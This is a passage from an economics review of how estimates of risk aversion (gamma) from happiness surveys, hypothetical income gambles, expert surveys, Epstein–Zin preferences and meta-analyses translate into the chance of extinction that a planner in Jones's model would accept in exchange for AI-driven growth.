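| European Quality of Life Survey | 8,175 | 1.19 | 0.87–1.52 |
| German Socio-Economic Panel | 78,877 | 1.26 | 0.90–1.63 |
| British Household Panel Survey | 43,484 | 1.30 | 0.97–1.62 |
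| All six | 212,114 | 1.26 | 1.16–1.37 |

No other method gives such consistent results. The British government takes its γ of 1.3 for inequality from this study. In Jones's model of a one-time risk, a γ of 1.26 means accepting a 17 percent chance of extinction for 10 percent growth, and the combined interval gives a range of 13 to 22 percent.

Cheerful people may earn more because they are cheerful, which would exaggerate the estimated effect of income on happiness. The German and British surveys interview the same people every year, so Layard and colleagues could compare each person's happiness at different incomes. The estimated effect shrank by about a third, but the curve had a similar shape, and γ depends only on the shape.

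### Whether the answer scale is linear

The method assumes that moving from 3 to 4 on the scale adds as much utility as moving from 8 to 9. If people are reluctant to give themselves a 9 or a 10, each point near the top covers more utility than one lower down, rich people are better off than their answers suggest, and the true γ is below 1.26. Similarly, in an experiment that Layard and colleagues cite, people who rated the length of noises from 1 to 7 rated the long ones too close together near the top of the scale. When the scale had no upper limit, their ratings were roughly proportional to the true lengths.

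Layard and colleagues looked for the same squeezing in the German survey. People's answers varied from year to year for no apparent reason, but less so among people near the top of the scale. If real happiness varies equally at every level, the top points on the scale must represent larger differences in happiness than the lower ones. When they corrected for this, γ fell only to 1.24.

The working paper seems to make this correction too small. The correction should equal the stretching of the scale, 0.153 per point, times the number of points happiness rises when log income rises by 1. In the German results, that number is between 0.36 and 0.7, but the calculation omits it, which has the same effect as setting it to 0.14. Including it lowers γ to between 1.15 and 1.2 and raises the tolerated risk to between 20 and 22 percent.

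Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, made the more basic objection that answers such as "very happy" and "pretty happy" only rank people's happiness. Suppose everyone in one group is pretty happy, while another group splits evenly between very happy and not too happy. We can't tell which group is happier on average without knowing how far apart the three answers are. Bond and Lang show that in large samples some stretching of the scale will almost always reverse the ranking of two groups. They examined nine well-known areas of happiness research and found none in which the order of the answers was enough to establish the result.

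Doubts about measuring or comparing feelings go back decades. According to the Happier Lives Institute, a wellbeing research organisation, economists had effectively given up on both until interest returned in the 1970s.

Replying to Bond and Lang, Caspar Kaiser and Maarten Vendrik argued that most reversals require people to use the scale very unevenly, and that the evidence suggests they use it roughly evenly. Shuo Liu and Nick Netzer measured how quickly people answer, since someone close to the border between two answers takes longer to choose. They rejected the usual statistical assumptions in some cases but found the conventional results broadly right.

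These replies mostly support findings about direction, such as that richer people are happier. An estimate of γ is more fragile because it depends on the shape of the curve, which changes if the scale is stretched unevenly. We can still work out how uneven the scale would have to be for γ to take a given value. In a typical survey, happiness rises by about 0.6 points when log income rises by 1. For the true γ to be 1, each point would have to add about one and a half times as much utility as the point below it, so the step from 8 to 9 would add nearly nine times as much as the step from 3 to 4. For the true γ to be 2, the step from 8 to 9 would have to add only about 1/500 as much as the step from 3 to 4. The first is unlikely and the second is absurd, so if reported happiness tracks utility at all, these surveys are strong evidence against a γ of 2 at ordinary incomes.

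### Happiness at high incomes

Layard and colleagues excluded the 5 percent of people with the highest incomes for someone with their characteristics and the 5 percent with the lowest, partly because such incomes are often errors or temporary. Their estimate therefore provides little evidence about the very rich, whose lives most resemble the future that Jones's planner is considering.

In 2010, Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton found that Americans' day-to-day mood stopped improving at about $75,000 a year, though their rating of their lives overall kept rising with log income. In 2021, Matthew Killingsworth used a phone app to ask about 33,000 employed Americans how they felt at random moments, and found that their mood rose steadily with log income far beyond $75,000. Killingsworth and Kahneman reanalysed the data with Barbara Mellers in 2023 and found a plateau, at about $100,000, only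 among roughly the unhappiest fifth of people. In 2024, Killingsworth reported that multimillionaires were considerably more satisfied with their lives than people earning over $500,000 a year.

If happiness is linear in log income, γ is 1, and the tolerated risk is 36 percent instead of 17 percent. But a bounded scale can't show whether this relationship continues indefinitely. In the American survey that Layard and colleagues used, happiness rises by 0.7 points when log income rises by 1. At that rate, a tenfold rise in income adds 1.6 points. A hundredfold rise adds 3.2, which would take someone who starts at 7 past the top of the scale.

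It's also unclear whether people would gain as much if everyone became richer together, because Layard and colleagues compare people only with others in the same country and year. According to the Economics Observatory, a website where economists explain research, high-income countries don't become happier over time, and the richer ones among them are no happier than the others after adjusting for social variables such as health and social networks. The adjustment probably removes some of the real benefit of income, since rich countries can spend more on health. Still, if relative consumption matters, as in some of the habit models, comparisons within a country overstate the gain from general growth.

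### Gambles over lifetime income

*Preference Parameters and Behavioral Heterogeneity* (Barsky, Juster and colleagues, 1997) measured risk aversion by asking people to choose between imaginary jobs. The questions were part of the Health and Retirement Study, which began in 1992 with Americans aged 51 to 61 and their spouses. Respondents imagine that they are the family's only earner and have a job that guarantees their current income for life. They can switch to an equally good job with an even chance of doubling that income for life and an even chance of cutting it by a third. The interviewer then asks about a cut of a half if they accept, or a fifth if they refuse. Later rounds added cuts of a tenth and three quarters.

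Each pattern of answers implies a range for γ. The shares in the table are from 2002.

| Largest cut the person would risk | Implied γ | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| None of those offered | above 7.5 | 44.8% |
| A tenth | 3.8–7.5 | 18.6% |
| A fifth | 2–3.8 | 15.3% |
| A third | 1–2 | 9.6% |
| A half | 0.3–1 | 6.1% |
| Three quarters | below 0.3 | 5.6% |

Kimball, Sahm and Shapiro (2008) turned these ranges into a distribution in *Imputing Risk Tolerance From Survey Responses*. They assumed that the logarithm of γ follows a bell curve, then chose the centre and width that made the observed answers most likely.

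Many of the answers are mistakes. Among 693 people who answered the same questions in 1992 and 1994, almost half changed category, and the correlation between their two answers was only 0.27. Kimball, Sahm and Shapiro assumed that people's true attitudes stay the same, so they treated changes in their answers as error. They also compared the original wording with a later version in which the respondent has to move because of allergies and both jobs are new. The original wording made people look slightly more cautious, probably because it let them keep the job they had. They estimate that stable differences in attitude account for only about 18 percent of the variation in answers to the original question.

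Errors push some people towards extreme answers, which has a large effect on the average. Without the correction, their figures imply a mean γ of about 34. With it, the mean is 8.2 and the median is 6.3, and the spread remains very wide:

| Percentile of respondents | γ | Tolerated risk for 10 percent growth |
|---|---|---|
| 5th | 1.9 | 5.5% |
| 25th | 3.9 | 1.0% |
| 50th | 6.3 | 0.4% |
| 75th | 10.3 | 0.1% |
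| 95th | 20.8 | 0.03% |

The correction is least convincing for people who tolerate a lot of risk. About 12 percent of the answers in 2002 imply a γ below 1, but the model treats nearly all of them as mistakes and puts fewer than 1 percent of people in that range. It assigns a γ of 4 to someone who would risk a cut of three quarters. The model uses a bell curve, which can't represent a small separate group of people who really do have a low γ. This limitation matters to a planner because the tolerated risk changes most when γ is low.

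People's answers do predict some of their behaviour. Kimball, Sahm and Shapiro's estimates imply that households at the 90th percentile of risk tolerance hold about 5 percentage points more of their financial wealth in shares than households at the 10th percentile, while the average household holds 16 percent. But risk tolerance is more than six times as high at the 90th percentile as at the 10th, and in the simplest theory of investment the fraction of wealth held in shares would differ by the same factor. The survey seems better at ranking people than at measuring their γ.

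### Rabin's theorem

If utility is isoelastic and people maximise expected utility, the size of a gamble shouldn't affect the estimate of γ. In their 2005 survey, Kimball and colleagues asked about one set of jobs that might double a person's income and another that might raise it by only 20 percent, with smaller possible cuts. The first set gave a mean γ of 6.6 and the second 24.4, although the same people tended to be cautious in both. Taken literally, a person with a γ of 24.4 would refuse any gamble with an even chance of losing 3 percent of lifetime income, however much they could win.

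Matthew Rabin had already proved in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (2000) that smaller bets lead to even stranger conclusions. Under expected utility, even slight caution about modest bets implies absurd caution about large ones. His argument starts with a person who would always turn down an even chance of losing $10 or winning $11, however rich or poor they were.

- Because they turn the bet down, the next $11 is worth no more to them than the last $10 they already have.
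- If they have just gained $11, that last $10 is part of it. Since marginal utility diminishes, it accounts for at most 10/11 of the utility of the $11.
- Each further $11 is therefore worth at most 10/11 as much as the $11 before it. Even an infinite number of such gains adds up to at most 11 times the value of the first.
- In the other direction, each $11 lost costs at least 1.1 times as much as the one before. Nine such losses, or $99, cost at least 14.9 times the value of the first gain.

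This person would therefore refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning any amount, however large. Almost nobody would do that, but plenty of people would refuse the $10 bet. With isoelastic utility and consumption of $40,000 a year, refusing it requires a γ of about 360.

Some economists reply that the absurd conclusion doesn't follow if people apply expected utility to gains and losses instead of to their total wealth. But then the curve describes how people feel about changes from their present position, not how the value of extra consumption falls as they get richer. The usual explanation for refusing the small bet is loss aversion, meaning that losses hurt people more than equal gains please them. Either way, answers about small stakes can't be used to estimate γ.

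The lifetime-income questions involve much larger stakes, so the curvature of utility should affect the answers more. Loss aversion probably still affects them too, since every risky job could leave people with less than they have now. A person with the median γ of 6.3 would refuse a gamble with equal chances of gaining unlimited wealth and losing 13 percent of their lifetime income. Some people may be that cautious, but it's hard to believe that half the population is.

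### Asking experts

In *Discounting Disentangled*, Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018) surveyed over 200 academics who had published on discount rates. They asked what rate governments should use for the distant future, and asked separately about impatience, γ, future growth and the risk-free interest rate. Answers for γ ranged from 0 to 5, with an average of 1.35 and a median of 1. In Jones's model, the tolerated risk is 14 percent at the average and 36 percent at the median.

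More than three quarters of the experts found a discount rate of 2 percent acceptable, but they could have done so while disagreeing about γ. With growth of 2 percent, the Ramsey rule gives that rate for a γ of 1 and no impatience, or for a γ of 0.5 and impatience of 1 percent. Most of the experts did not follow the simple Ramsey rule when they recommended a rate, so many of them may have given a value for γ only because the survey asked for one.

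How to interpret the experts' answers depends on how they understood the question. Experts who summarised the research they had read were repeating estimates from saving, taxes and happiness, so a planner who already has those estimates would count them twice by adding the experts' answers. Others may have been making a moral judgement about how much weight to give people who will be richer than we are. Economists have no special authority on that, and Nesje, Freeman and colleagues later ran an expert survey on discounting that included philosophers as well as economists. Some experts may have answered 1 simply because logarithmic utility is convenient. The experts were thinking about ordinary economic growth, and few can have considered whether their number would also suit a choice between tenfold consumption and extinction.

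### Why happiness and gambles give different answers

The gap between 1.26 and 6.3 is too large to be explained by sampling error. A likely explanation is that the two kinds of survey measure different things. Happiness surveys compare how people feel at different incomes. Answers to questions about hypothetical gambles also reflect loss aversion, dislike of uncertainty and fear of regret. Someone whose happiness rises equally with every doubling of income might still refuse an even chance of doubling or halving their income, because losing their house would hurt far more than never having owned it.

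When Kimball and colleagues asked people directly how much more valuable extra money is to a poorer family than to a richer one, the answers fell in between. The mean γ was 2.99 when respondents considered a family with twice their own income, and 2.28 when they considered one with half. Respondents apparently favoured whichever family was like their own, and this difference alone moves the tolerated risk from 1.9 to 3.5 percent. Aversion to inequality was only weakly correlated with aversion to risk, at about 0.3.

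Jones's planner needs to know how much better life becomes as consumption rises. Happiness surveys give more direct evidence of this than gambles do, despite the problems with their scales. A planner may also want to be cautious about risk for its own sake, but raising γ to 6 would be a poor way to model this because it would also imply that people gain almost nothing from becoming much richer.

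## Epstein–Zin preferences and the risk of extinction

A planner could be very cautious about extinction and still think that people gain a great deal from becoming richer. Isoelastic expected utility rules this combination out because γ determines both attitudes. It also requires ψ to equal 1/γ, which doesn't fit market evidence well. A relative risk aversion of 10 would require a ψ of 0.1, but many estimates from saving are higher.

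*Substitution, Risk Aversion, and the Temporal Behavior of Consumption and Asset Returns* (Epstein and Zin, 1989) develops preferences that separate relative risk aversion from the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, ψ. In Jones's problem, ψ would determine how much a faster growth path is worth, and relative risk aversion would determine how the planner treats the gamble on survival. But the standard formula gives absurd answers about death when relative risk aversion is 1 or more, and most finance papers use values well above 1.

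### The formula

Epstein–Zin preferences express the utility of a whole future, U, in units of consumption. U is the constant yearly amount that a person would like as much as the future they actually face. Write c for this year's consumption, U₁ for utility from next year onwards, and α (alpha) for relative risk aversion. Then

S = (E[U₁^(1−α)])^(1/(1−α))

U = [(1−β) × c^(1−1/ψ) + β × S^(1−1/ψ)]^(1/(1−1/ψ)).

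The first line deals with risk by replacing the uncertain future with its sure equivalent, S. A higher α makes S lower. The second line deals with time by averaging this year's consumption with S, where β is the weight on the future. If ψ is low, the average stays close to the smaller of the two amounts, so being much richer in one year than in another adds little. U₁ comes from the same formula a year later, which makes the preferences recursive. If α equals 1/ψ, the two lines lead to the same choices as isoelastic utility with γ equal to α.

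Suppose someone consumes $40,000 this year, and a coin toss decides whether they consume $80,000 or $20,000 next year. To keep the example short, nothing happens after that and both years have equal weight. The sure equivalent of next year's gamble is $32,000 if α is 2 and $21,600 if α is 10. Averaging it with this year's $40,000 gives U:

| | α = 2 | α = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ψ = 0.5 | $35,600 | $28,100 |
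| ψ = 1.5 | $35,900 | $29,900 |

Only the top left combination is possible under isoelastic utility. Here α matters much more than ψ, because the example contains a large risk and consumption does not grow on average once that risk is included. If the person were certain to consume $80,000 next year, α would not affect U, which would be $53,300 with a ψ of 0.5 and $57,700 with a ψ of 1.5.

### Long-run risk

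Weil (1989) applied these preferences to the equity premium and still needed a relative risk aversion of 45. *Risks for the Long Run* (Bansal and Yaron, 2004) reduced this to 10 by changing the assumptions about growth. Weil had assumed that each year's growth is independent of the last. In Bansal and Yaron's model, expected growth drifts slowly up and down, and a change in the outlook takes nearly three years to fade by half, so even slightly bad news lowers consumption for a long time. The drift is almost invisible from month to month because it accounts for only 4.4 percent of the variation in consumption growth. Uncertainty about growth also changes over time in the model.

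| α | ψ | Does uncertainty vary? | Equity premium | Safe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | no | 1.2% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 1.5 | no | 4.2% | 1.3% |
| 7.5 | 1.5 | yes | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| 10 | 1.5 | yes | 6.8% | 0.9% |
| Observed, 1929–1998 | | | 6.3% | 0.9% |

The first two rows differ only in ψ. Bad news about growth reduces expected dividends, but it also lowers interest rates, which supports share prices. When ψ is low, interest rates fall enough to offset much of the effect of lower dividends. When ψ is 1.5, they fall less, so shares lose value as the outlook worsens, and cautious investors want a large premium for holding them.

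The slow drift is hard to confirm. Bansal and Yaron accept that statistical tests on samples of realistic length can barely distinguish it from no drift, so most of the support for it comes from the share prices that the model is meant to explain. A ψ of 1.5 also conflicts with Hall's estimates of 0.2 or less. Bansal and Yaron argue that Hall's method underestimates ψ when uncertainty varies over time. This may be true of Hall's regressions, but it can't explain the estimate of 0.1 from British mortgages, which comes from jumps in the rates that lenders offer at a given moment. Chen, Favilukis and Ludvigson (2013), in *An estimation of economic models with recursive preferences*, estimated ψ and relative risk aversion from asset returns. They also found a ψ above 1, but their estimates of relative risk aversion ranged from 17 to 60.

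### Paying to hear the news early

Separating α from 1/ψ also implies that people care about when they learn about their future, even if they can't act on the information. Suppose the person in the coin example could see the result before this year begins, but couldn't change what they consume in either year. Under isoelastic utility, they would pay nothing for this. With an α of 10 and a ψ of 1.5, seeing the coin early raises U from $29,900 to $31,200, so they would give up about 4 percent of their consumption in both years to see it early. U rises because the formula now applies α to a gamble over the two-year average, which includes this year's safe $40,000 and so varies less than next year's consumption alone. In general, people with Epstein–Zin preferences want to learn early if α is greater than 1/ψ and late if it is smaller.

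*How Much Would You Pay to Resolve Long-Run Risk?* (Epstein, Farhi and Strzalecki, 2014) calculates what share of their consumption the people in Bansal and Yaron's model would give up for ever to have all uncertainty about their lifetime consumption settled next month. The share is 31 percent with an α of 10 and 24 percent with an α of 7.5. With an α of 10, they would give up 57 percent to remove the risk altogether, so they would pay more than half as much for information they can't use as for eliminating the risk.

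Disaster models have the same problem. Epstein and colleagues calculate that people would give up 18 percent of their consumption for early news in Barro's model, with an α of 4 and a ψ of 2, and 42 percent in Jessica Wachter's, where the probability of disaster varies over time. With an α of 10 and a ψ of 1.5, the figure is under 10 percent if growth has no slow drift and no disasters, but that model can't explain share prices.

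In real life, early news is useful because people can change their plans, so it is hard to imagine a case in which it isn't. People may also want early news because waiting makes them anxious. Epstein and colleagues reply that anxiety would make a gamble harder to bear the longer the wait for its result, so people would change their minds as the date approached, which these preferences don't allow. They admit that their objection rests on introspection, since they know of no experiment or market that measures how much people would give up for early news. Still, a third of lifetime consumption is an implausible amount to give up for knowledge that nobody can use. A planner therefore has good reason not to treat an α of 10 and a ψ of 1.5, taken from finance, as a description of what people want.

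Economists are still looking for ways to separate attitudes to time and risk without this side effect. Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026) set out conditions on preferences and asset returns under which people can keep the two attitudes separate, stick to their plans, and be indifferent to when they learn the outcome.

### What the formula implies about death

Since U is an amount of consumption, the natural value for death is zero. Suppose that humanity survives the arrival of AI with probability 1 − δ and then has a future worth U_AI. The sure equivalent of the gamble is

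S = [(1−δ) × U_AI^(1−α) + δ × 0^(1−α)]^(1/(1−α)).

If α is below 1, the second term is zero and S is (1−δ)^(1/(1−α)) × U_AI. A 10 percent chance of extinction then reduces the value of the future by 19 percent if α is 0.5, and by 65 percent if α is 0.9. If α is above 1, the second term is infinite, because it raises zero to a negative power, and S is zero. S is also zero in the limit as α approaches 1. A planner with a relative risk aversion of 1 or more would therefore refuse any risk of extinction, however small the risk and however large the finite improvement in survivors' lives.

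This is a defect of the formula and should not guide policy. The same planner would refuse to end all poverty if doing so carried a one in a trillion chance of extinction. An asteroid could also hit the Earth with or without AI, so every option has a value of zero and the planner cannot choose between them.

Models of saving and investment include the risk that a person dies, and they usually assume an α above 1. They avoid the zeros by leaving out the second term. With an α of 10, a 10 percent chance of death then multiplies the value of the future by 0.9^(−1/9), or 1.012, which makes the person better off. A planner who applied the same formula to extinction would pay to increase the risk. *Recursive Preferences, the Value of Life, and Household Finance* (Bommier, Harenberg et al., 2020) points out that papers using this approach implicitly treat death as better than any life.

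Bommier and colleagues show that valuing death wrongly matters even in a model where nobody can affect their risk of dying, because it determines which outcome a cautious person guards against. If death is bad, a more risk-averse person spends more while young and buys fewer annuities, so that they lose less if they die early. If the model treats a long life as the bad outcome, it predicts the opposite.

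Another possibility is to give death a positive value, as if it were a life on a very low income. The figures here are new calculations that combine Jones's assumptions with the Epstein–Zin formula. For an α of 2 and a v of 6, death has to be as good as living on one seventh of the average American's consumption, which is the $5,700 threshold that Jones's formula implies. With a ψ of 0.5, the tolerated risk also matches Jones's, at 4.9 percent. For an α of 10, death has to be as good as living on $25,600 a year, so everyone who consumes less would be better off dead. The planner would then accept an extinction risk of only 1 in 28,000 if ψ is 0.5 and 1 in 3 million if it is 1.5. The higher ψ makes the planner more cautious because it makes ordinary growth worth more, so humanity has more to lose.

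### Relative risk aversion below 1

Economists who study the value of life have mostly kept the value of death at zero and set α below 1. Julien Hugonnier, Florian Pelgrin and Pascal St-Amour did this in 2013. Córdoba and Ripoll did the same in their 2013 working paper, *Beyond Expected Utility in the Economics of Health and Longevity*, and developed the approach further in *Risk Aversion and the Value of Life* (2017).

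Córdoba and Ripoll wanted a formula in which life is worth living at every income. They cite a calculation in which the usual added constant makes life worse than death below a threshold of just under a dollar a day. More than a billion people had less than that, yet studies of Indian factory workers who earned $778 a year put the value of a statistical life at about $1 million or more. They set ψ at 0.8 and chose α to match the American value of a statistical life, which gave an α of 0.57 for a value of $4.5 million and 0.74 for $9 million. Even a value of $36 million would raise α only to 0.85.

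With these numbers, α is below 1/ψ, so people prefer to hear news about their health late. Córdoba and Ripoll consider this realistic because many people at risk of Huntington's disease, which is incurable, choose not to take the genetic test. Investors in the long-run risk model have the opposite preference, so someone who accepted both models would have to believe that people are more averse to financial risks than to risks to their lives.

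The approach has a serious flaw when ψ is below 1. In an example from Bommier and colleagues, a person who may live for one period or two decides how much to save for the second. The person has no impatience, a ψ of 0.5, an α of 0.5 and a 10 percent chance of surviving to the second period. Under the formula, they should save 91 percent of their money, even though they would be better off saving less whether they lived or died. The high risk of death makes the second period's sure equivalent very low, and someone with a low ψ dislikes having one period much worse than another, so they save more to make up for it. *A Comment on Two Recent Contributions on the Value of Life* (2016) shows that over a whole lifetime, with a ψ below 1 and realistic death rates, the only solution to the formula is a utility of zero for everybody. *Recursive Preferences and the Value of Life. Theory and Application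 to Epidemics* (2024) concludes that preferences of this form require a ψ above 1 as well as an α below 1.

These problems don't arise with a single risk of extinction at the start, so we can apply the formula to Jones's planner. For a small risk, a life is worth 1/(1−α) times the consumption it contains, so α must be 5/6 to match a v of 6. With Jones's growth and discount rates, the planner would tolerate a 17 percent risk if ψ is 0.5 and a 49 percent risk if ψ is 1. Jones's own formula gives 4.9 percent and 36 percent, respectively.

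The planner accepts higher risks in this version because v, the value of a year of life relative to a year's consumption, is six at every income, whereas in Jones's model it rises as people get richer. If v never rises, a planner who faces a 1 percent annual risk and 10 percent growth never stops using AI, and extinction eventually becomes almost certain. The planner would accept any risk below 100 percent in exchange for infinite consumption, even if ψ is well below 1. Separating risk from time in this way makes the planner accept more risk because it removes the upper bound on utility that a γ above 1 provides.

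### Extra caution about lifetime utility

A planner can be more cautious about extinction while keeping the rest of Jones's model. Take his lifetime welfare U, with a value of zero for extinction, and suppose that the planner maximises the expected value of √U instead of U. The square root is a curve that flattens out, so a better future adds less than it did before, relative to the loss of everything. The planner is indifferent when

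(1−δ) × √U(with AI) = √U(without AI).

For γ = 1, welfare is 350 without AI and 550 with it, so the tolerated risk is 1 − √(350/550), or 20 percent, compared with 36 percent for Jones's planner. For γ = 2, it is 1 − √(325/341.7), or 2.5 percent, compared with 4.9 percent. The square-root results are illustrative calculations from Jones's working-paper numbers, and Jones doesn't report these results. A planner who maximised the expected value of U^0.1 would tolerate 4.4 percent for γ = 1 and 0.5 percent for γ = 2, and one who maximised the expected logarithm of U would tolerate no risk.

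A planner can't work out which power of U to use from estimates of risk aversion based on share prices or hypothetical jobs. If the planner maximises the expected value of U^(1−k), their relative risk aversion for small gambles over a constant level of consumption is γ + k/v. Using the square root means that k is 0.5, which adds only 0.08 to relative risk aversion when v is 6. No survey could detect that difference, yet using the square root halves the extinction risk that the planner accepts. Raising relative risk aversion from 2 to 10 in this way would require a k of 48, but a planner with a k of 1 or more accepts no risk of extinction at all.

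The square root is suitable only for a single gamble. If the planner faces new risks every year, the square root makes their choices depend on how much utility people have enjoyed in the past. Bommier and colleagues recommend an exponential form, known as risk-sensitive preferences, which Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent introduced in 1995. For a one-time risk, it amounts to maximising the expected value of 1 − e^(−kU), where a higher k means more caution. Its main attraction is that, unlike the saver in the previous example, a person with these preferences never picks an option when another would turn out better in every possible case. *On Monotone Recursive Preferences* (Bommier, Kochov and Le Grand, 2017) found that several of the models suggested by Epstein, Zin and Weil lack this property.

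If k equals 1 divided by welfare without AI, this planner would accept up to a 27 percent chance of extinction for a future twice as good as the one without AI. The square-root planner would accept up to 29 percent, and Jones's planner up to 50 percent.

| The planner maximises the expected value of | γ = 1, 10% growth | γ = 1, infinite consumption | γ = 2, 10% growth | γ = 2, infinite consumption |
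|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 36% | any risk below 100% | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| √U | 20% | any risk below 100% | 2.5% | 3.6% |
| 1 − e^(−kU) | 20% | 37% | 2.8% | 4.1% |

For 10 percent growth, the square root and the exponential give similar answers, but they differ greatly when γ is 1 and consumption becomes infinite. The square root of infinity is infinite, so the square-root planner accepts any risk. The exponential has a ceiling, so the exponential planner accepts a risk of at most 37 percent. A planner who uses the exponential can therefore keep logarithmic utility and avoid the conclusion that Jones found unappealing.

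Risk-sensitive preferences have drawbacks too. People who have them still prefer early news, and if γ is constant and above 1, a sufficiently poor life still counts as worse than death. Nobody has measured k for a planner who faces extinction.

### A planner facing the collapse of civilisation

The closest application is to climate change. Bommier, Lanz and Zuber (2014), in *Models-as-Usual for Unusual Risks?*, compared two planners in an economy where pollution raises the yearly risk of an irreversible collapse, which could mean the end of humankind. One planner adds up utility over time and discounts the future because of impatience. The other is not impatient but is averse to risk over lifetime utility, with an exponential form like the one above. Bommier and colleagues chose the parameters so that both planners would behave identically if pollution did not affect the risk. When pollution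 does raise the risk, the second planner cuts emissions much faster. In their simulation, the extra aversion had about the same effect on policy as multiplying the yearly risk of collapse by 100.

The abstract of the published version (2015) does not give that multiple and reports only a "much higher" value of reducing the risk. According to a summary from the Paris School of Economics, society would generally pay around ten times as much to reduce the risk as it would in standard models.

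The two formulas show where a factor of ten could come from. If consumption is constant and both planners use the same utility function, the second planner values a reduction in risk more highly than the first does, by a factor equal to the discount rate divided by the background risk of collapse. With a discount rate of 2 percent and a background risk of 0.2 percent a year, the factor is ten. An extra unit of consumption matters to the second planner mainly if civilisation collapses soon, because that is when lifetime utility would be low. Since an early collapse is unlikely, this planner readily gives up consumption to make it even less likely. We can't tell from market interest rates which planner is right, because both discount the future at the same rate.

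### Should a planner be more cautious than the people they represent?

If total utility is proportional to the number of people, the square-root planner considers a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as bad as the certain death of 19 percent of the population, compared with 10 percent for Jones's planner. The best reason for the extra caution is that it fits the common view that extinction is worse than the same expected number of separate deaths.

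Doing so means giving up Harsanyi's result that social welfare is a weighted sum of individual utilities. Suppose γ is 1 and everyone alive, thinking only of themselves, would accept a 30 percent risk of death in return for the growth that AI brings. The square-root planner, who accepts at most 20 percent, would forbid it. It is hard to justify overruling a unanimous choice for the sake of the people who made it. The planner could instead appeal to the interests of people not yet born, or to the value of humanity's survival apart from individual welfare. These are ethical claims that evidence about γ or α can't settle.

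Growiec and Prettner give an evolutionary reason for treating the risk of individual death differently from the risk of extinction. Births can make up for individual deaths but not for extinction, so people may be more willing to risk their own lives than humanity should be to risk its existence. Their model nevertheless uses a single parameter for both time and risk. They describe applying it to extinction as "uncharted territory", and the predecessors they name, including Jones, use the same isoelastic formula.

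They suggest that a planner who gives extinction extra weight would in effect have a higher discount rate, and they report results for a range of rates. A higher discount rate could represent extra caution about a danger spread evenly over time, but not about a one-time risk. In Jones's model with γ = 2, raising the discount rate from 2 to 4 percent increases the tolerated risk from 4.9 to 5.7 percent.

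## What the pooled estimates say and the tolerated risk each implies

Estimates of γ from single studies run from about 0.1 to well over 20, so economists have tried to combine them in meta-analyses, which average the results of many studies and usually give more weight to the more precise ones. Of the three meta-analyses that bear on γ, one gives about 1.6, another about 3, and the third anything from 1 to 7 depending on the field. In Jones's model of a one-time risk, a planner would tolerate an 8.5 percent chance of extinction if γ is 1.6, and a 1.9 percent chance if it is 3.

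### An average of American and British studies

To find a value of γ that governments could use in cost-benefit analysis, Acland and Greenberg (2023) gathered 1,711 estimates from 158 studies of the United States and Britain. About 140 of the studies regress consumption growth on interest rates. The rest use consumer demand, insurance, taxes, happiness surveys or expert opinion. The average γ is 1.61. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.18 to 2.05, which corresponds to tolerated risks from 21 percent down to 4.6 percent.

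Each study gets a single weight, which is smaller if its estimates are imprecise or if it reports many of them. Acland and Greenberg left out ten studies. Six gave no standard errors. The other four were laboratory experiments that looked far more precise than they were because they counted every choice as independent evidence. One of these had 47 participants and 4,418 choices.

The averages for different groups of studies are some way apart:

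| Studies | Average γ | Tolerated risk for 10 percent growth |
|---|---|---|
| Saving over time | 1.7 | 7% |
| Consumer demand | 1.2 | 20% |
| United States | 1.7 | 7% |
| Britain | 1.3 | 15% |
| Before 2000 | 1.9 | 5.5% |
| Since 2000 | 1.1 | 26% |

The consumer demand studies estimate γ from how purchases of a good such as food respond to income and price. If the enjoyment of food doesn't depend on what else people buy, γ is roughly the income response divided by the price response. Suppose food takes 15 percent of the budget, a 1 percent rise in income raises food purchases by 0.5 percent, and a 1 percent rise in price lowers them by 0.4 percent. Then γ is about 1.2.

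Acland and Greenberg tested all the differences together, found none statistically significant, and took this as a reason for confidence in the overall average. That confidence seems too strong, because their interval is wide enough that the test could easily miss a real difference, and the gap between older and newer studies changes the tolerated risk almost fivefold.

Acland and Greenberg also set aside some evidence for a much lower γ. James Hammitt showed in 2017 that γ can't exceed the percentage by which the value of a statistical life rises when income rises by 1 percent. One meta-analysis puts that percentage at about 0.6. In Jones's formula the percentage equals γ + 1/v, so if v is 6, γ would be only about 0.4. Acland and Greenberg object that the theory reduces people's complicated feelings about death to a simple calculation of expected utility. It's hard to raise the same objection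 while using Jones's model, because the model derives the planner's value of life from that calculation.

### Publication bias in estimates of ψ

Havranek examined only the saving regressions, but for many more countries. He collected 2,735 estimates of ψ from 169 published studies, which average 0.5. The 33 studies in the five leading general-interest journals average 0.9. Someone who trusted those journals would put γ at about 1.1 and tolerate a 25 percent risk.

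Theory rules out a negative ψ, so a researcher who finds one will probably suspect the data and try something else. There is no matching limit on the high side. Suppose the true ψ is 0.1. Studies with a standard error of 0.05 will nearly all produce positive estimates, which will average about 0.1. Studies with a standard error of 1 will produce estimates mostly between −2 and 2. If researchers publish only the positive ones, those will average about 0.8. Published estimates from imprecise studies will therefore be higher on average than those from precise studies, which wouldn't happen if researchers published everything.

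Havranek measured this pattern with the regression

reported ψ = ψ₀ + b × standard error + noise.

Without publication bias, b should be zero. ψ₀ is what a perfectly precise study would find. He estimated b at 2.1 and ψ₀ at almost exactly zero. We would expect a b of 2 if the true ψ were zero and researchers kept trying until their estimate was twice its standard error, the usual threshold for statistical significance. He calculated that researchers may leave as many as three quarters of negative estimates unpublished.

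The correction lowers the estimates from household data less. Their corrected average is about 0.2, or 0.3 to 0.4 for people who own assets, the group to which the Euler equation applies. Elminejad and colleagues report that the best guess in the final version of Havranek's paper, published in 2015, is one third, which implies a γ of 3. Correcting for publication bias therefore lowers the tolerated risk from the 25 percent implied by the leading journals to 1.9 percent.

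The correction could go too far if the precision of estimates is related to their size for some reason other than selective reporting. For example, household surveys are noisier than national accounts but might give a higher ψ because they measure it better. Havranek allowed for 30 characteristics of the studies and still found a b of about 2, so differences in method probably don't explain most of the pattern. The highest upper limit he found for ψ among asset holders was 0.8, which would make γ at least 1.25 and the tolerated risk at most 17 percent.

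### Why overlapping data give 1.6 and 3

Acland and Greenberg took all but one of their saving studies from a database that Havranek and his colleagues assembled, yet their γ is about half as large. They used only two countries, which accounts for some of the difference. They also averaged γ instead of ψ and did not correct for publication bias.

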